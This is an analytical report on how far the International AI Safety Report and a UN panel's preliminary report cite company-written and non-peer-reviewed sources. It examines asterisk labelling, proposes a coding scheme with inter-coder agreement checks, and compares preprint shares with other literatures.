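# How far international AI safety assessments rely on industry-authored and non-peer-reviewed sources

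## The reports and the kinds of sources they cite

An international AI safety assessment is a report in which an appointed group of experts summarises research on artificial intelligence for many governments. The longer-running of the two main examples is the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. The other comes from a United Nations panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. Neither group sets out to run experiments on AI systems, so what governments learn from them depends on the sources they can find to cite. Some of those sources come from the companies that build the systems, or were published without any outside check.

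### How the two assessments came about

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries present, together with the European Union and the United Nations, agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the founding rules from February 2024, calls for syntheses of the scientific literature but acknowledges that "not all sources used will be peer-reviewed", because the field moves too fast. (In peer review, outside researchers check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.) The rules allow unreviewed material on condition that the writers cite only high-quality sources.

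The interim version of Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the work of 75 experts, came out in May 2024. It lists what high quality might mean: an original contribution, fair treatment of earlier literature and of objections, a clear account of methods and their limits, and influence among scientists. Nothing on the list concerns the authors' employer, and a document could meet every item without outside review. Influence is also an odd criterion for very recent work, since papers need time to become influential.

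Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. Two shorter "key updates" came later that year, one on capabilities and risks on 15 October and one on safeguards and risk management on 25 November. The organisers said in PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) that the field was changing too quickly for a single annual report. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 and seems to be the latest publication in the series as of October 2026. It has a narrower scope, covering only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaving out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. This affects the sources, because the research literature on frontier AI is the newest and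 companies own most of the systems.

More than thirty people wrote the 2026 edition. Their listed affiliations are universities, think tanks, research institutes and organisations that test models, and none is a company that develops general-purpose AI. An advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gave technical feedback. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the 2025 edition but is not among the countries named in 2026. AI companies commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. Any influence from company material is easiest to measure in the reference list.

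Bengio and colleagues describe their report as "a synthesis of the existing research". The parts closest to new evidence are the capability forecasts they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and the scenarios they developed with the OECD.

The UN established its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. According to the UN (2026), the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two assessments are not entirely separate. The panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The *Preliminary Report* is broader than the Bletchley series and covers seven domains, including economic effects, human rights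 and child safety as well as the science of AI.

### What stands in the reference list

The entries in the 2026 edition's reference list were produced in very different ways. In a system card, which some firms call a model card, a developer describes a model and reports its own tests of it. OpenAI's "GPT-5 System Card" of 2025 is a typical entry. Cards range from a few pages to well over a hundred, and the developer decides which tests to run and which results to publish.

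For the image generator Midjourney v7, the report cites an update on the company's own website. Such a page can establish that a product exists and what its maker claims for it, but little else, and the company can rewrite it at any time. These limits matter less when the report only needs to identify a product. Both Midjourney v7 and GPT-5 first appear in a table of examples of general-purpose AI, where the maker is the natural source. The limits would matter a good deal if the same page were cited for a claim about safety.

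The "Qwen3 Technical Report" is closer to a research paper. Staff at the Chinese company Alibaba wrote it to describe how they trained a family of language models and how the models scored on standard tests. They posted it on arXiv, a public server where researchers share papers for free. A paper posted on such a server without peer review is called a preprint, even if it is reviewed later. "Safety Pretraining", by Pratyush Maini and eight co-authors, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, is also an arXiv preprint, about making models safer from the first stage of training onwards. The two entries look almost alike in the reference list, with the same server and year, but Alibaba's staff were evaluating their employer's product.

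The writers also cite peer-reviewed conference papers and journal articles. "Attention Is All You Need", published in the 2017 proceedings of the NeurIPS conference, introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The journal articles include "A Typology of Artificial Intelligence Data Work", which James Muldoon and three co-authors published in *Big Data & Society* in 2024.

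Institutes and public bodies publish another group of the cited sources. "Governing Through the Cloud" (2024), which covers the role computing providers could play in AI regulation, is a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research programme. The 2026 report also cites a government publication, the series' own 2025 edition, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published. That edition is also a summary, so a reader who follows the reference has to go one step further to reach the evidence.

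Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and Epoch AI, measure AI models they did not build. METR estimates how long a task an AI system can complete. Epoch AI tracks scores on difficult tests and is among the sources for a chart of test results in the 2025 edition. These groups often publish on their own websites. Librarians call material published outside journals, conferences and academic presses grey literature, a term that also covers system cards and company web pages. Some institutes ask outsiders to read a draft, but the institute that wrote the report still decides whether to publish it, whereas in peer review someone else makes that decision.

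### Why "on arXiv" does not mean "never reviewed"

Computer scientists publish most of their peer-reviewed work through conferences, while researchers in medicine and economics use journals. Authors submit a complete paper to a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three best known in machine learning. Several researchers read it, usually without knowing who wrote it, and send criticisms. The authors reply, and a more senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. The leading conferences reject most submissions. A decision takes about four months, and the conference takes place a few months later.

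Most authors post a paper on arXiv at about the time they submit it for peer review, and other researchers start to use it. By the time the reviewers decide, the field has moved on. arXiv's moderators check that a paper fits its subject category and looks like scholarship, but they do not judge whether its results are right.

An arXiv reference therefore identifies only the version cited, and counting every arXiv entry as unreviewed would misclassify some papers. For example, the 2026 list cites as preprints two papers that ICLR accepted. One is the 2014 paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio himself on the "attention" mechanism in machine translation, which was accepted for the 2015 conference. The other is the 2020 paper by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google that applied transformers to images, which was accepted for 2021.

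The size of this error depends on the kind of document. It mostly affects research papers, especially older ones, which have had years to be accepted at a conference. Companies seldom submit system cards or technical reports for review, so an arXiv reference to one usually does mean that no independent reviewer has approved the text. A preprint from the autumn of 2025 also had almost no chance to get through conference review by the following February.

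### The evidence dilemma

In the January 2025 edition, Bengio called the reason for relying on such recent material the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities sometimes advance quickly and unexpectedly, while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures. If it waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. Bengio and colleagues built the 2026 edition around the same problem. The UN panel describes a similar "evidence challenge", in which governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may lose the chance to act before that evidence becomes conclusive.

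This is strictly a dilemma for policymakers, but it also applies to writing an assessment. An assessment can either use only peer-reviewed studies and describe the systems of a year or two ago, or use whatever is public to describe current systems.

GPT-5 shows how little time the reports have to include peer-reviewed studies of new models. OpenAI released the model and its system card in August 2025. NeurIPS had closed its submissions for that year in May. ICLR, the next of the three big machine-learning conferences, took papers until late September and announced its decisions in late January 2026. The 2026 edition drew on evidence published before December 2025, with at least one exception, a report on DeepSeek-V3.2 from December itself. It could therefore cite the system card, but a study of GPT-5 that had passed review at either conference would have come too late.

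Something similar had happened a year earlier. After the writing period for the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, but before publication, OpenAI shared early test results for o3, a model it had not yet released. Bengio added a Chair's note at the front of the report, saying that o3 had done markedly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning, and had achieved a breakthrough on one test he had thought out of reach until recently. He said readers should keep these results in mind when reading the report's risk assessments, but warned that there was no public information about the model's real-world capabilities. The report, written by 96 experts, therefore opened with a qualification based largely on a company's announcement, although François Chollet, who designed the test Bengio had thought out of reach, had separately published o3's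 score on it.

Including the unreviewed o3 results in the first edition was probably not a mistake. Bengio took them as a sign that giving a model more computing power for each problem might overcome earlier limitations, and a year later Bengio and colleagues reported that the technique had led to particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks. Leaving the results out would have made the first edition less accurate about where the field was heading. But this is a single case, and an outsider could check part of the claim, so it gives little reason for confidence in company results that nobody else can test.

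The time pressure in this dilemma explains the unreviewed sources but not the industry-authored ones, meaning those published by an AI company or written mostly by its employees, because a university group can post a preprint as quickly as a company can. Assessments rely on industry-authored sources because companies have more access to the models. Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, highlights the UN panel's finding that 91% of notable AI models originated in the private sector. Developers can test a model before its release and see how customers use it afterwards. Outsiders can do so only if the developer lets them, and Bengio noted in the interim report that companies often do not give independent auditors the access they need for rigorous work. A slower assessment would therefore contain more reviewed sources, since more papers would have had time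 to pass peer review, but it might well contain about as many company sources.

### Authorship, review and data

Three questions about a source are easily confused: who wrote it, whether outside researchers reviewed it, and who produced its data. The answers vary independently, as a few examples from the two full editions show.

| Source | Who wrote it | Peer review | Who produced the data |
|---|---|---|---|
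| GPT-5 System Card (2025) | OpenAI | None | Mostly OpenAI, with some results from outside testers such as METR |
| Paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of molecules (2024) | Mostly staff of Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs | Yes, at *Nature* | The developers ran the model and compared its predictions with structures that other laboratories had determined |
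| "Safety Pretraining" (2025) | Mostly university researchers | None for the version in the list | The authors, from models they trained |
| Chart of o3's test scores in the Chair's note (2025) | Bengio, an academic | No journal or conference review | AI companies and the makers of the tests |

The label "industry" or "independent" alone describes only a source's authorship. Companies produced both the AlphaFold 3 paper and the GPT-5 card, but the AlphaFold 3 paper passed peer review at one of the best-known scientific journals. The chart of o3's scores has an academic author but relies partly on numbers that companies supplied about their own models.

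The source of the data is the hardest of these things to tell from a reference list, and for some claims it matters most. Bengio and colleagues list the use of AI tools in cyber operations by criminals and state-associated groups among their main developments, and they attribute this finding to security analyses by AI companies. The companies can see such use because it happens on their own services. If a university team wrote a paper on those analyses and it passed peer review, its facts would still come from the companies' records. The 2026 report marks references it counts as industry-affiliated with an asterisk, but this paper would not get one because the rule is based on publishers and authors.

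## Deciding what counts as an industry or unreviewed source

The 2026 edition marks "industry-affiliated" references with an asterisk, but the marking follows a narrower rule than the printed one, and does so inconsistently. Counting the asterisks would be the quickest way to measure how much of the edition comes from industry, but the count would be unreliable.

### The wording of the asterisk rule

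According to a note at the head of the 2026 reference list, an asterisk marks entries that either were published by a for-profit AI company or have more than half of their authors affiliated with such a company. The authorship criterion applies to papers of any kind, including those in journals and conference proceedings.

Earlier notes applied the author test only to preprints. Bengio used this limit in the interim report of May 2024, and it remained in the January 2025 edition and the first of the two key updates, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (October 2025).

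| Edition | Publisher test | Author test |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | An AI company | At least 50% of the authors of a preprint |
| First full edition, January 2025 | A for-profit AI company | At least 50% of the authors of a preprint, going by the affiliations it lists |
| First key update, October 2025 | An AI company | At least 50% of the authors of a preprint |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | A for-profit AI company | More than half of the authors of a paper |

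The change from "at least 50%" to "more than half" affects only papers with exactly half their authors from industry. "Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems", a 2025 preprint in the October update's list, seems to be one. Five of its ten authors appear to have worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Hugging Face or Anthropic. It has an asterisk under the old wording and would lose it under the new one.

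In the January 2025 note, Bengio also warned that the classification relied only on the affiliations printed in the publications and "should not be considered exhaustive". The October 2025 and 2026 notes omit this warning, though the 2026 list needed it just as much.

### Where the asterisks depart from the rule

Many well-known papers that company researchers published at conferences and in journals still have no asterisk, although dropping the preprint limit should have added one. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer has none, although six of its eight authors gave Google as their affiliation and the other two had done the work there. The papers on AlphaFold 3, PaLM-E (a Google model for controlling robots), Conformer (a Google speech-recognition model) and InstructGPT (OpenAI's method of training a model on human feedback) have none either, nor does the Google paper on chain-of-thought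 prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps. "Tree of Thoughts", a 2023 conference paper on letting a model explore several lines of reasoning, is a closer case, with a majority of four authors at Google DeepMind and the other three at Princeton.

In a hand count of the first 138 entries in the 2026 list, 54 had asterisks, and at least ten reviewed papers met the author test but had none. In that part of the list, roughly one in six of the sources that should have an asterisk therefore lack one.

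The pattern makes sense if the writers were still applying the old rule. The best evidence is how the two key updates cite the study in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its R1 reasoning model. The October update cites the preprint, with an asterisk. Six weeks later, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025) cites the version since published in *Nature*, without an asterisk, although the authors still worked for DeepSeek. Similarly, Bengio cited the conference version of Google's 2020 paper on applying transformers to images in the interim report without an asterisk, while the 2026 edition cites the preprint with one. The writers may also have copied old entries without rechecking them, since five of the reviewed company papers named above were already in the interim report's list, also without asterisks.

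The old rule is defensible if the asterisk is a warning, because a warning matters less for a paper that outside reviewers have accepted than for a system card. But "industry-affiliated" is then the wrong name for it, since the writers use the asterisk to mean something close to "from a company and not peer-reviewed". An audit needs to treat those as two separate questions. A count of asterisks will understate how much of the list companies wrote, and it leaves out all the unreviewed work from universities and think tanks.

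Some entries probably should not have an asterisk. Octo, an open-source model for controlling robots, has one even though only three of its 18 authors were at Google DeepMind and the others were at Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from the scientific literature, came mostly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. Its asterisk would be right if the institute counted as a for-profit company, but the paper on the institute's own language model, OLMo 2, appears in the same list without one. The October update also labels FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, inconsistently. FutureHouse's preprint on Robin, a system for automating scientific discovery, has an asterisk, while its web page about errors in a benchmark does not.

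A survey of how businesses use AI, from McKinsey's AI arm QuantumBlack, raises a different problem. QuantumBlack sells AI services and gains when other firms adopt them, but it is not one of the developers whose models the assessments are mainly about. Whether the survey's asterisk is correct depends on what "AI company" means, and none of the four notes defines the term.

Other errors look like slips. The October update omits the asterisk from Google DeepMind's announcement of Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. It also leaves one off a page on Anthropic's website about its red team, the staff who probe the company's models for dangerous capabilities, although the next three entries, from OpenAI, Google Cloud and Anthropic, all have one. The November update omits the asterisk from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By 2026 the writers had corrected the entries for Genie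 3 and the system card. Because of such corrections, a rise or fall in asterisks between editions may reflect better proofreading rather than a change in the sources.

### Three codes for each source

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by recording authorship, review status and the origin of the data in separate columns, and deciding each one independently. Copying the asterisk into a fourth column would show where the new coding differs from it.

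The author code has three values. A source is "company" if an AI company published it or if more than half of its authors list one as their affiliation. It is "mixed" if at least one author does but no more than half do, and "outside" if none do. An AI company is any for-profit firm that develops or sells AI models or services, which includes QuantumBlack but not the Allen Institute. Others may draw that line elsewhere, but it matters more that the auditor keeps a written list of decisions about organisations, so that each one is classified the same way every time. Such a list would have prevented the inconsistencies over the Allen Institute and FutureHouse.

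A coder can't tell which papers have industry authors from the reference list alone, because the entries give no affiliations and cut long author lists to the first 17 names and the last. The coder has to open each paper, which is probably most of the work in such an audit.

The review code also has three values. "Reviewed" means the version cited had passed peer review. "Reviewed elsewhere" means the entry points to a preprint, but a journal or conference had accepted the paper by the time the assessment came out. Everything else is "unreviewed", including system cards, company web pages and most institute reports.

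Peer-reviewed journals also publish items that are not peer reviewed. The 2026 edition cites a *Nature* news story, written by a journalist and not refereed, about DeepMind and OpenAI models solving olympiad mathematics problems at the level of top students. Readers can tell such items from research papers by *Nature*'s identifiers. After the publisher's prefix, these begin with "d41586" for news and comment and "s41586" for research papers.

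The data code records who was in a position to produce the evidence:

- "Self-reported": the people who built or run a system also supplied the data about it, whether from tests or from customer records.
- "By permission": outsiders produced the data, but could do so only because the developer gave them special access or private records.
- "Open": outsiders could have gathered the data without asking, for example from a model that anyone can download, a service that anyone can pay for, or official statistics.
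- "None": the source makes an argument or proposal, or reviews other people's work.

If more than one value fits, the coder picks the earliest on the list, which is the one that leaves outsiders least able to check the result.

University researchers also test their own systems, so self-reported results don't always come from industry. Company researchers, in turn, sometimes test systems built by others. In "The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper in the October update's list, Apple researchers tested other companies' reasoning models. The source is "company" by author but "open" by data. Apple competes with those companies, so its researchers were not disinterested, but a university group could have run the same tests.

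The table below shows how the codes apply to some hard-to-classify entries from the 2025 and 2026 lists. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) co-wrote the study of "affective use" in the table, which looked at emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

| Entry | Asterisk | Author | Review | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer paper (2017) | No | Company | Reviewed | Self-reported |
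| DeepSeek-R1 preprint (2025) | Yes | Company | Reviewed elsewhere | Self-reported |
| Octo preprint (2024) | Yes | Mixed | Reviewed elsewhere | Self-reported |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5 (2025) | No | Outside | Unreviewed | By permission |
| Study of affective use of ChatGPT (2025) | No | Mixed | Unreviewed | Self-reported |
| *Nature* news story on olympiad mathematics (2025) | No | Outside | Unreviewed | Mostly self-reported |

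Four of the six rely at least partly on results that a company supplied about its own system, and only the DeepSeek preprint has an asterisk. These entries were chosen because they are difficult, so the proportion is not an estimate for a whole list.

### Rules for the hard cases

Mixed authorship is the most common difficulty. A majority rule treats a paper with 49% company authors differently from one with 51%, and there is no good reason for the line to fall there. The coder should therefore record the fraction as well as the code, so that others can apply a different threshold. Authors with two affiliations need a separate rule, and the simplest is to count them as company authors if the paper lists any company for them. The result can depend on this rule and on which organisations count as AI companies. OpenVLA, which presents another robot-control model in the 2026 list, has authors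 from Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, Google DeepMind, the start-up Physical Intelligence and the Toyota Research Institute. Company authors make up about half of the total if the Toyota institute counts as an AI company, and well under half if it does not.

The affective-use study shows why a mixed paper needs the data code as well. Only four of its eleven authors were at OpenAI, so it would not count as an industry paper under any version of the author test. But part of the study analysed a large number of ChatGPT conversations, which only OpenAI holds. The MIT researchers could not have done that part without the company, and no rival group can repeat it.

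Non-profit evaluators and government institutes are "outside" by author, since they neither sell AI nor belong to a company that does. Their data code depends on each piece of work. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is "by permission", because METR could report on the model at its release only through access OpenAI had given it beforehand. METR's 2025 study of how AI tools affect the speed of experienced programmers is "open", because METR recruited the programmers itself and they used tools that were on sale. The data code also needs care for work by the UK's AI Security Institute. Its May 2024 evaluation results, which the October update cites, cover five models from major companies without naming them. A reader can use the scores to judge the general state of the technology but cannot connect one to a product. Where an evaluator discloses that the developer could read or approve the text before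 publication, the coder should record that in a note.

University researchers may have company ties that a list of affiliations doesn't show, such as a grant, free use of a model, shares or a board seat. The "Safety Pretraining" preprint looks like university work, but one of its authors, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, had joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The best rule is probably to leave the author code as "outside" and record the tie separately. Researchers disclose such ties unevenly, so changing the author code would mainly reclassify those who are open about them. Under this rule, however, the share of "company" sources is only a lower bound on industry's involvement in the literature.

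If a preprint was peer reviewed later, this scheme codes its status as of the date the assessment was published, because the assessment's writers could not have known about later decisions. A study of the sources cited in public comments, which a later section compares with these reports, coded review status at the date of citation for much the same reason. An audit of what the writers relied on should use what was known at the time, even though a paper is no worse before it is accepted than after. Recording the date of acceptance allows the figures to be calculated both with and without later acceptances. Titles can change between preprint and publication, so the coder should search by author as well as by exact title. DeepSeek's preprint, for example, was called "Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning", while the *Nature* title has "Incentivizes Reasoning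 in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning".

Sometimes a reference list contains both the preprint and the published version of a paper. References 57 and 104 in the 2026 edition are the 2023 preprint and 2024 journal version of an audit of AI training dataset licences by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. The October update also cites both the preprint and the conference version of a position paper on formal mathematical reasoning. An auditor measuring the reference list should count both entries, while one counting separate studies should treat the pair as one reviewed study. Either choice is reasonable as long as the auditor states it.

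Unlike the other two codes, the data code can change from one citation to the next. The GPT-5 system card, for example, includes some outside testers' results, so its code depends on which result the assessment used. For a count of the whole list, the coder can go by the source's main body of data, but anyone checking a particular claim has to code the source again for that claim.

### Checking that two coders agree

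These rules leave room for judgement, so two people should code the same sample without consulting each other and then compare results. The plain percentage of matching codes is a flattering measure. If most sources in a list come from outside industry, two coders who answer "outside" nearly every time will agree on most entries without having read any of them. In 1960 the American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, now called Cohen's kappa, that corrects for this:

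κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, have each sorted 40 references into "company" and "not company". The numbers are invented.

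| | Ben: company | Ben: not company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: company | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Ana: not company | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Total | 13 | 27 | 40 |

They agree on 12 + 24 = 36 of the 40, so pₒ is 0.90. Ana answered "company" for 15 of the 40 and Ben for 13, so both would answer "company" by chance in 15/40 × 13/40 = 0.122 of cases, and both would answer "not company" in 25/40 × 27/40 = 0.422. Adding the two gives a pₑ of 0.544. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544), or about 0.78.

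Now suppose that company sources are rare. Ana and Ben both answer "company" for one reference, each of them does so alone for two others, and they agree that the remaining 35 are not from companies. They still agree on 36 of the 40, but pₑ is now 0.861 and kappa falls to about 0.28. The low figure is fair because they agreed on only one of the five references that at least one of them labeled "company".

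Conventions for interpreting kappa vary, but many researchers consider a value above 0.8 good and one below about 0.6 a sign that the rules need rewriting. An auditor should calculate kappa separately for each code, using the same formula with more labels, and should expect the data code to have the lowest value because it requires the most interpretation. If a value is poor, the coders can discuss the entries they disagreed on, revise the rule and test it on new references, since agreement on the old ones would show only that they remember the discussion.

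The sample has to be random because the reference list follows the order of citation, and the 2026 edition begins with a table of example AI systems. As a result, 31 of the first 39 entries have an asterisk, compared with 14 of the next 72. Coders who practised on the first page would see mostly companies' own accounts of their models, such as technical reports and system cards, which are easy to code. They would see few of the mixed-authorship conference papers they are likely to disagree on.

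An auditor can also use kappa to check the asterisk, treating it as one coder and themselves as the other, and could then recheck the entries on which the two differ. But a high kappa shows only that two coders applied a rule in the same way. If Ana and Ben both assumed that a paper in *Nature* cannot be an industry source, they would agree about AlphaFold 3 but both misclassify it.

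## Comparing the shares with other literatures

In a hand count of the first 100 references in the 2026 edition, taking each entry in the version listed, 54 of the 77 research papers (70%) are preprints. Whether 70% is high depends on what other assessments cite, and what other people cite when they write about AI for governments. Nobody seems to have run a study designed for that comparison. The closest studies cover public comments, academic papers and policy documents, but their percentages measure different things, and some should not be compared with the 70%.

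### Public comments on American AI rules

US federal agencies generally have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined what commenters cited in responses to 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from 10 agencies. After dropping comments shorter than two pages and duplicates from mass campaigns, they kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments. A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers sorted 26,540 of them by type. About 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources.

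Preprints made up 1,867 (41.9%) of the 4,451 research citations whose review status the researchers classified. The raw share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but these differences were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for comment length and for organisations that had commented several times. The researchers also checked a random sample of 180 papers by hand and found that they had coded the review status of 169 correctly.

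The 1,867 citations refer to only 921 distinct preprints, and 401 of those (43.5%) later passed peer review. An older estimate for computer science is as high as 66%. Tran and colleagues attribute the gap to the newest preprints having had little time to get through review, so the 43.5% will probably rise.

The researchers also examined how often commenters cited research by their own organisation. Businesses did so 117 times, and 75 of those citations (64.1%) were to preprints, compared with 48.6% for civil society groups and 38.5% for universities. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for businesses is 55% to 72%), and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Still, it suggests that when organisations cite their own research to regulators, companies are more likely than universities to cite it before it has been peer reviewed. Self-citation was more common among universities,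 whose own work made up 40.3% of the research they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. The researchers' later remark that business commenters "most often refer to their own research" therefore does not fit their figures.

### Setting 70% against 41.9%

The 2026 edition's share is 28 percentage points higher than the commenters'. In principle, the whole gap could come from how the two counts treat papers that had already passed review. The hand count recognizes an acceptance only if the reference shows it, whereas Tran and colleagues looked up when each paper passed review and counted it as reviewed if that date came before the comment.

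To bring the 70% down to 41.9% under their rule, 22 of the 54 preprints (41%) would need to have been accepted somewhere before the 2026 edition came out. That share is high but not absurd in a field where up to two-thirds of preprints may eventually be published. There is reason to expect fewer, because the first 39 entries are mostly companies' accounts of their own models, which seldom go to review. Even if all of the next 61 entries were research papers, at least 16 of the 77 would have to come from those 39. Some of the gap would therefore probably remain, but an auditor would have to look up all 54 preprints to know how much.

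Tran and colleagues counted every citation, so a preprint that ten commenters cited counts ten times, while a reference list includes it once. On average, each preprint in their data received two citations. They do not give the number of distinct reviewed articles, so readers cannot tell whether counting each source once would raise or lower the 41.9%.

The writers also needed different literatures. The commenters were answering questions from 10 agencies with different responsibilities and may have drawn on fields such as law and medicine, where journals dominate. The 2026 edition covers only emerging risks, where the research is newer. Its first 100 references are not a random sample, and even a random sample of 77 papers would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

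The comparison also depends on which sources are counted. Preprints are 54% of the first 100 entries of all kinds in the assessment, but only about 7% of all the citations in the comments, because commenters mostly cited websites. This nearly eightfold gap partly reflects the fact that 77% of the assessment's entries are research papers, compared with 20% of the commenters' citations. The preprint share among research papers is the fairer measure of review status, because a writer could lower the share among all sources just by citing more news stories.

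### Academic papers on AI policy

Tran and colleagues say their 41.9% "tracks nearly identically" with a 2025 study by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne. They report that the study found the citation of preprints in "AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. But those documents are academic publications. In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, an earlier version of the study, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) explain that they took their data from the Web of Science, an index of scholarly literature, and did not examine official policy documents or government publications.

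The two percentages also measure different things. Suh and colleagues counted a publication if it cited at least one arXiv preprint. A paper with 60 references, one of them a preprint, counts in full towards their rate, but would add one preprint and 59 other sources to a count of citations. If about 40% of papers cite any preprints, preprints almost certainly make up far less than 40% of all the papers' references. The similarity between the two figures is a coincidence and does not suggest that around 40% is normal for writing on AI policy.

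The yearly rates still give a useful sense of how quickly the habit spread:

| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | 31.4% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| 2021 | 43.6% | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| 2023 | 50.4% | 40.9% | 44.9% |
| 2024 | 37.8% | 38.4% | 42.2% |

A summary running from 5% to 40% leaves out the fall in the rate in all three places in 2024. Suh and colleagues give Europe's 2024 rate as 48.1% in their text, but the counts in their table, 633 of 1,647 publications, give 38.4%. Their search terms were "AI" and "policy". In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, so the search probably picked up some technical papers unrelated to government. Such papers tend to cite arXiv heavily, which would raise the rate.

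Biology provides a better match for these figures. In *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, Miura and Sakata (2026) looked at citations from long-established journals, with a focus on biology, and also measured the share of articles that cite at least one preprint. That share peaked in 2021 at nearly one in five. In the same year, the combined rate for Suh and colleagues' three regions was 38%, about twice as high. Part of the difference arises because Miura and Sakata left out citations to a preprint when the journal version had already appeared, while Suh and colleagues kept them. However, Miura and Sakata covered six preprint servers and Suh and colleagues only one. The two fields probably do differ in their citation habits, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

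Miura and Sakata also calculated how often authors would cite preprints if they had no preference between preprints and journal articles. In that case, preprints' share of citations would match their share of everything available to cite. The actual rate was 10 to 20 times lower. Authors in these journals have become more willing to cite preprints since the mid-2010s, but they still strongly favour journal articles. A similar calculation would be worth doing for AI.

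A similar calculation for the 2026 edition would show whether its writers favoured preprints over reviewed papers or cited them in proportion to what was available. If preprints made up 80% of recent papers on frontier AI, a 70% share in the edition would mean that the writers favoured reviewed work. If preprints made up 50%, the same share would mean that the writers favoured preprints. The 80% and 50% figures are hypothetical, and the real figure seems to be unknown.

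The share of non-peer-reviewed sources is probably high, given how computer scientists now publish. In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed computing researchers about their use of preprints. Five put every paper on arXiv or a similar server, two had never posted any, and the rest posted some. Most said they posted preprints because of pressure to publish quickly. Many also said they now posted earlier because conferences had dropped rules that made authors wait for acceptance. The group was too small to give a percentage for the field, but earlier posting makes an assessment more likely to cite a paper before reviewers have decided on it.

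### Policy documents in general

Tran and colleagues thought they were comparing their work with official policy documents. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, studied 17.5 million of these documents in Overton, a database that collects documents from governments, think tanks and intergovernmental organisations and detects their references. Only 7.7% contained any reference to scholarly work. The figure was 4.7% for government documents, 20.9% for those from intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% for those from think tanks.

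The *International AI Safety Report* cites far more research than nearly all documents in Overton, but this is a weak test of an assessment because most government documents do not set out to review a body of research. Of the documents in Overton, 99% have 32 scholarly references or fewer, while the first 100 entries in the 2026 edition's reference list include more than twice that many research papers.

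Overton would also be a poor tool for auditing an AI assessment. It identifies scholarly references by searching Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers give to articles. Murat and colleagues then kept only the DOIs they found in at least one of four academic databases. System cards normally have no DOI, and neither do most ICLR papers. arXiv gives its preprints DOIs but registers them with a different agency. An auditor who ran the 2026 edition through Overton would therefore probably miss many of its unreviewed sources and some reviewed ones, which would make the edition look more like a review of journal articles than it is. Murat and colleagues warn of similar gaps for documents in Chinese and Japanese, which often cite local literature without DOIs.

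### The climate panel's references

Another international assessment is a fairer comparison than policy documents in general. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for the world's governments. Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk counted the references in its Third Assessment Report, published in 2001. Peer-reviewed journal articles reportedly made up 84% of the references in the volume on physical science, 59% in the volume on impacts and adaptation, and 36% in the volume on limiting climate change.

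The wide spread across the three volumes probably comes from their subject matter rather than from attitudes to peer review, because the same organisation produced all three. Physicists and chemists publish in journals, while much of what is known about energy technologies and their costs appears in reports from governments, agencies and companies. An AI assessment is more like the volume on limiting climate change than the one on physical science, because companies and other organisations outside universities hold much of the relevant information.

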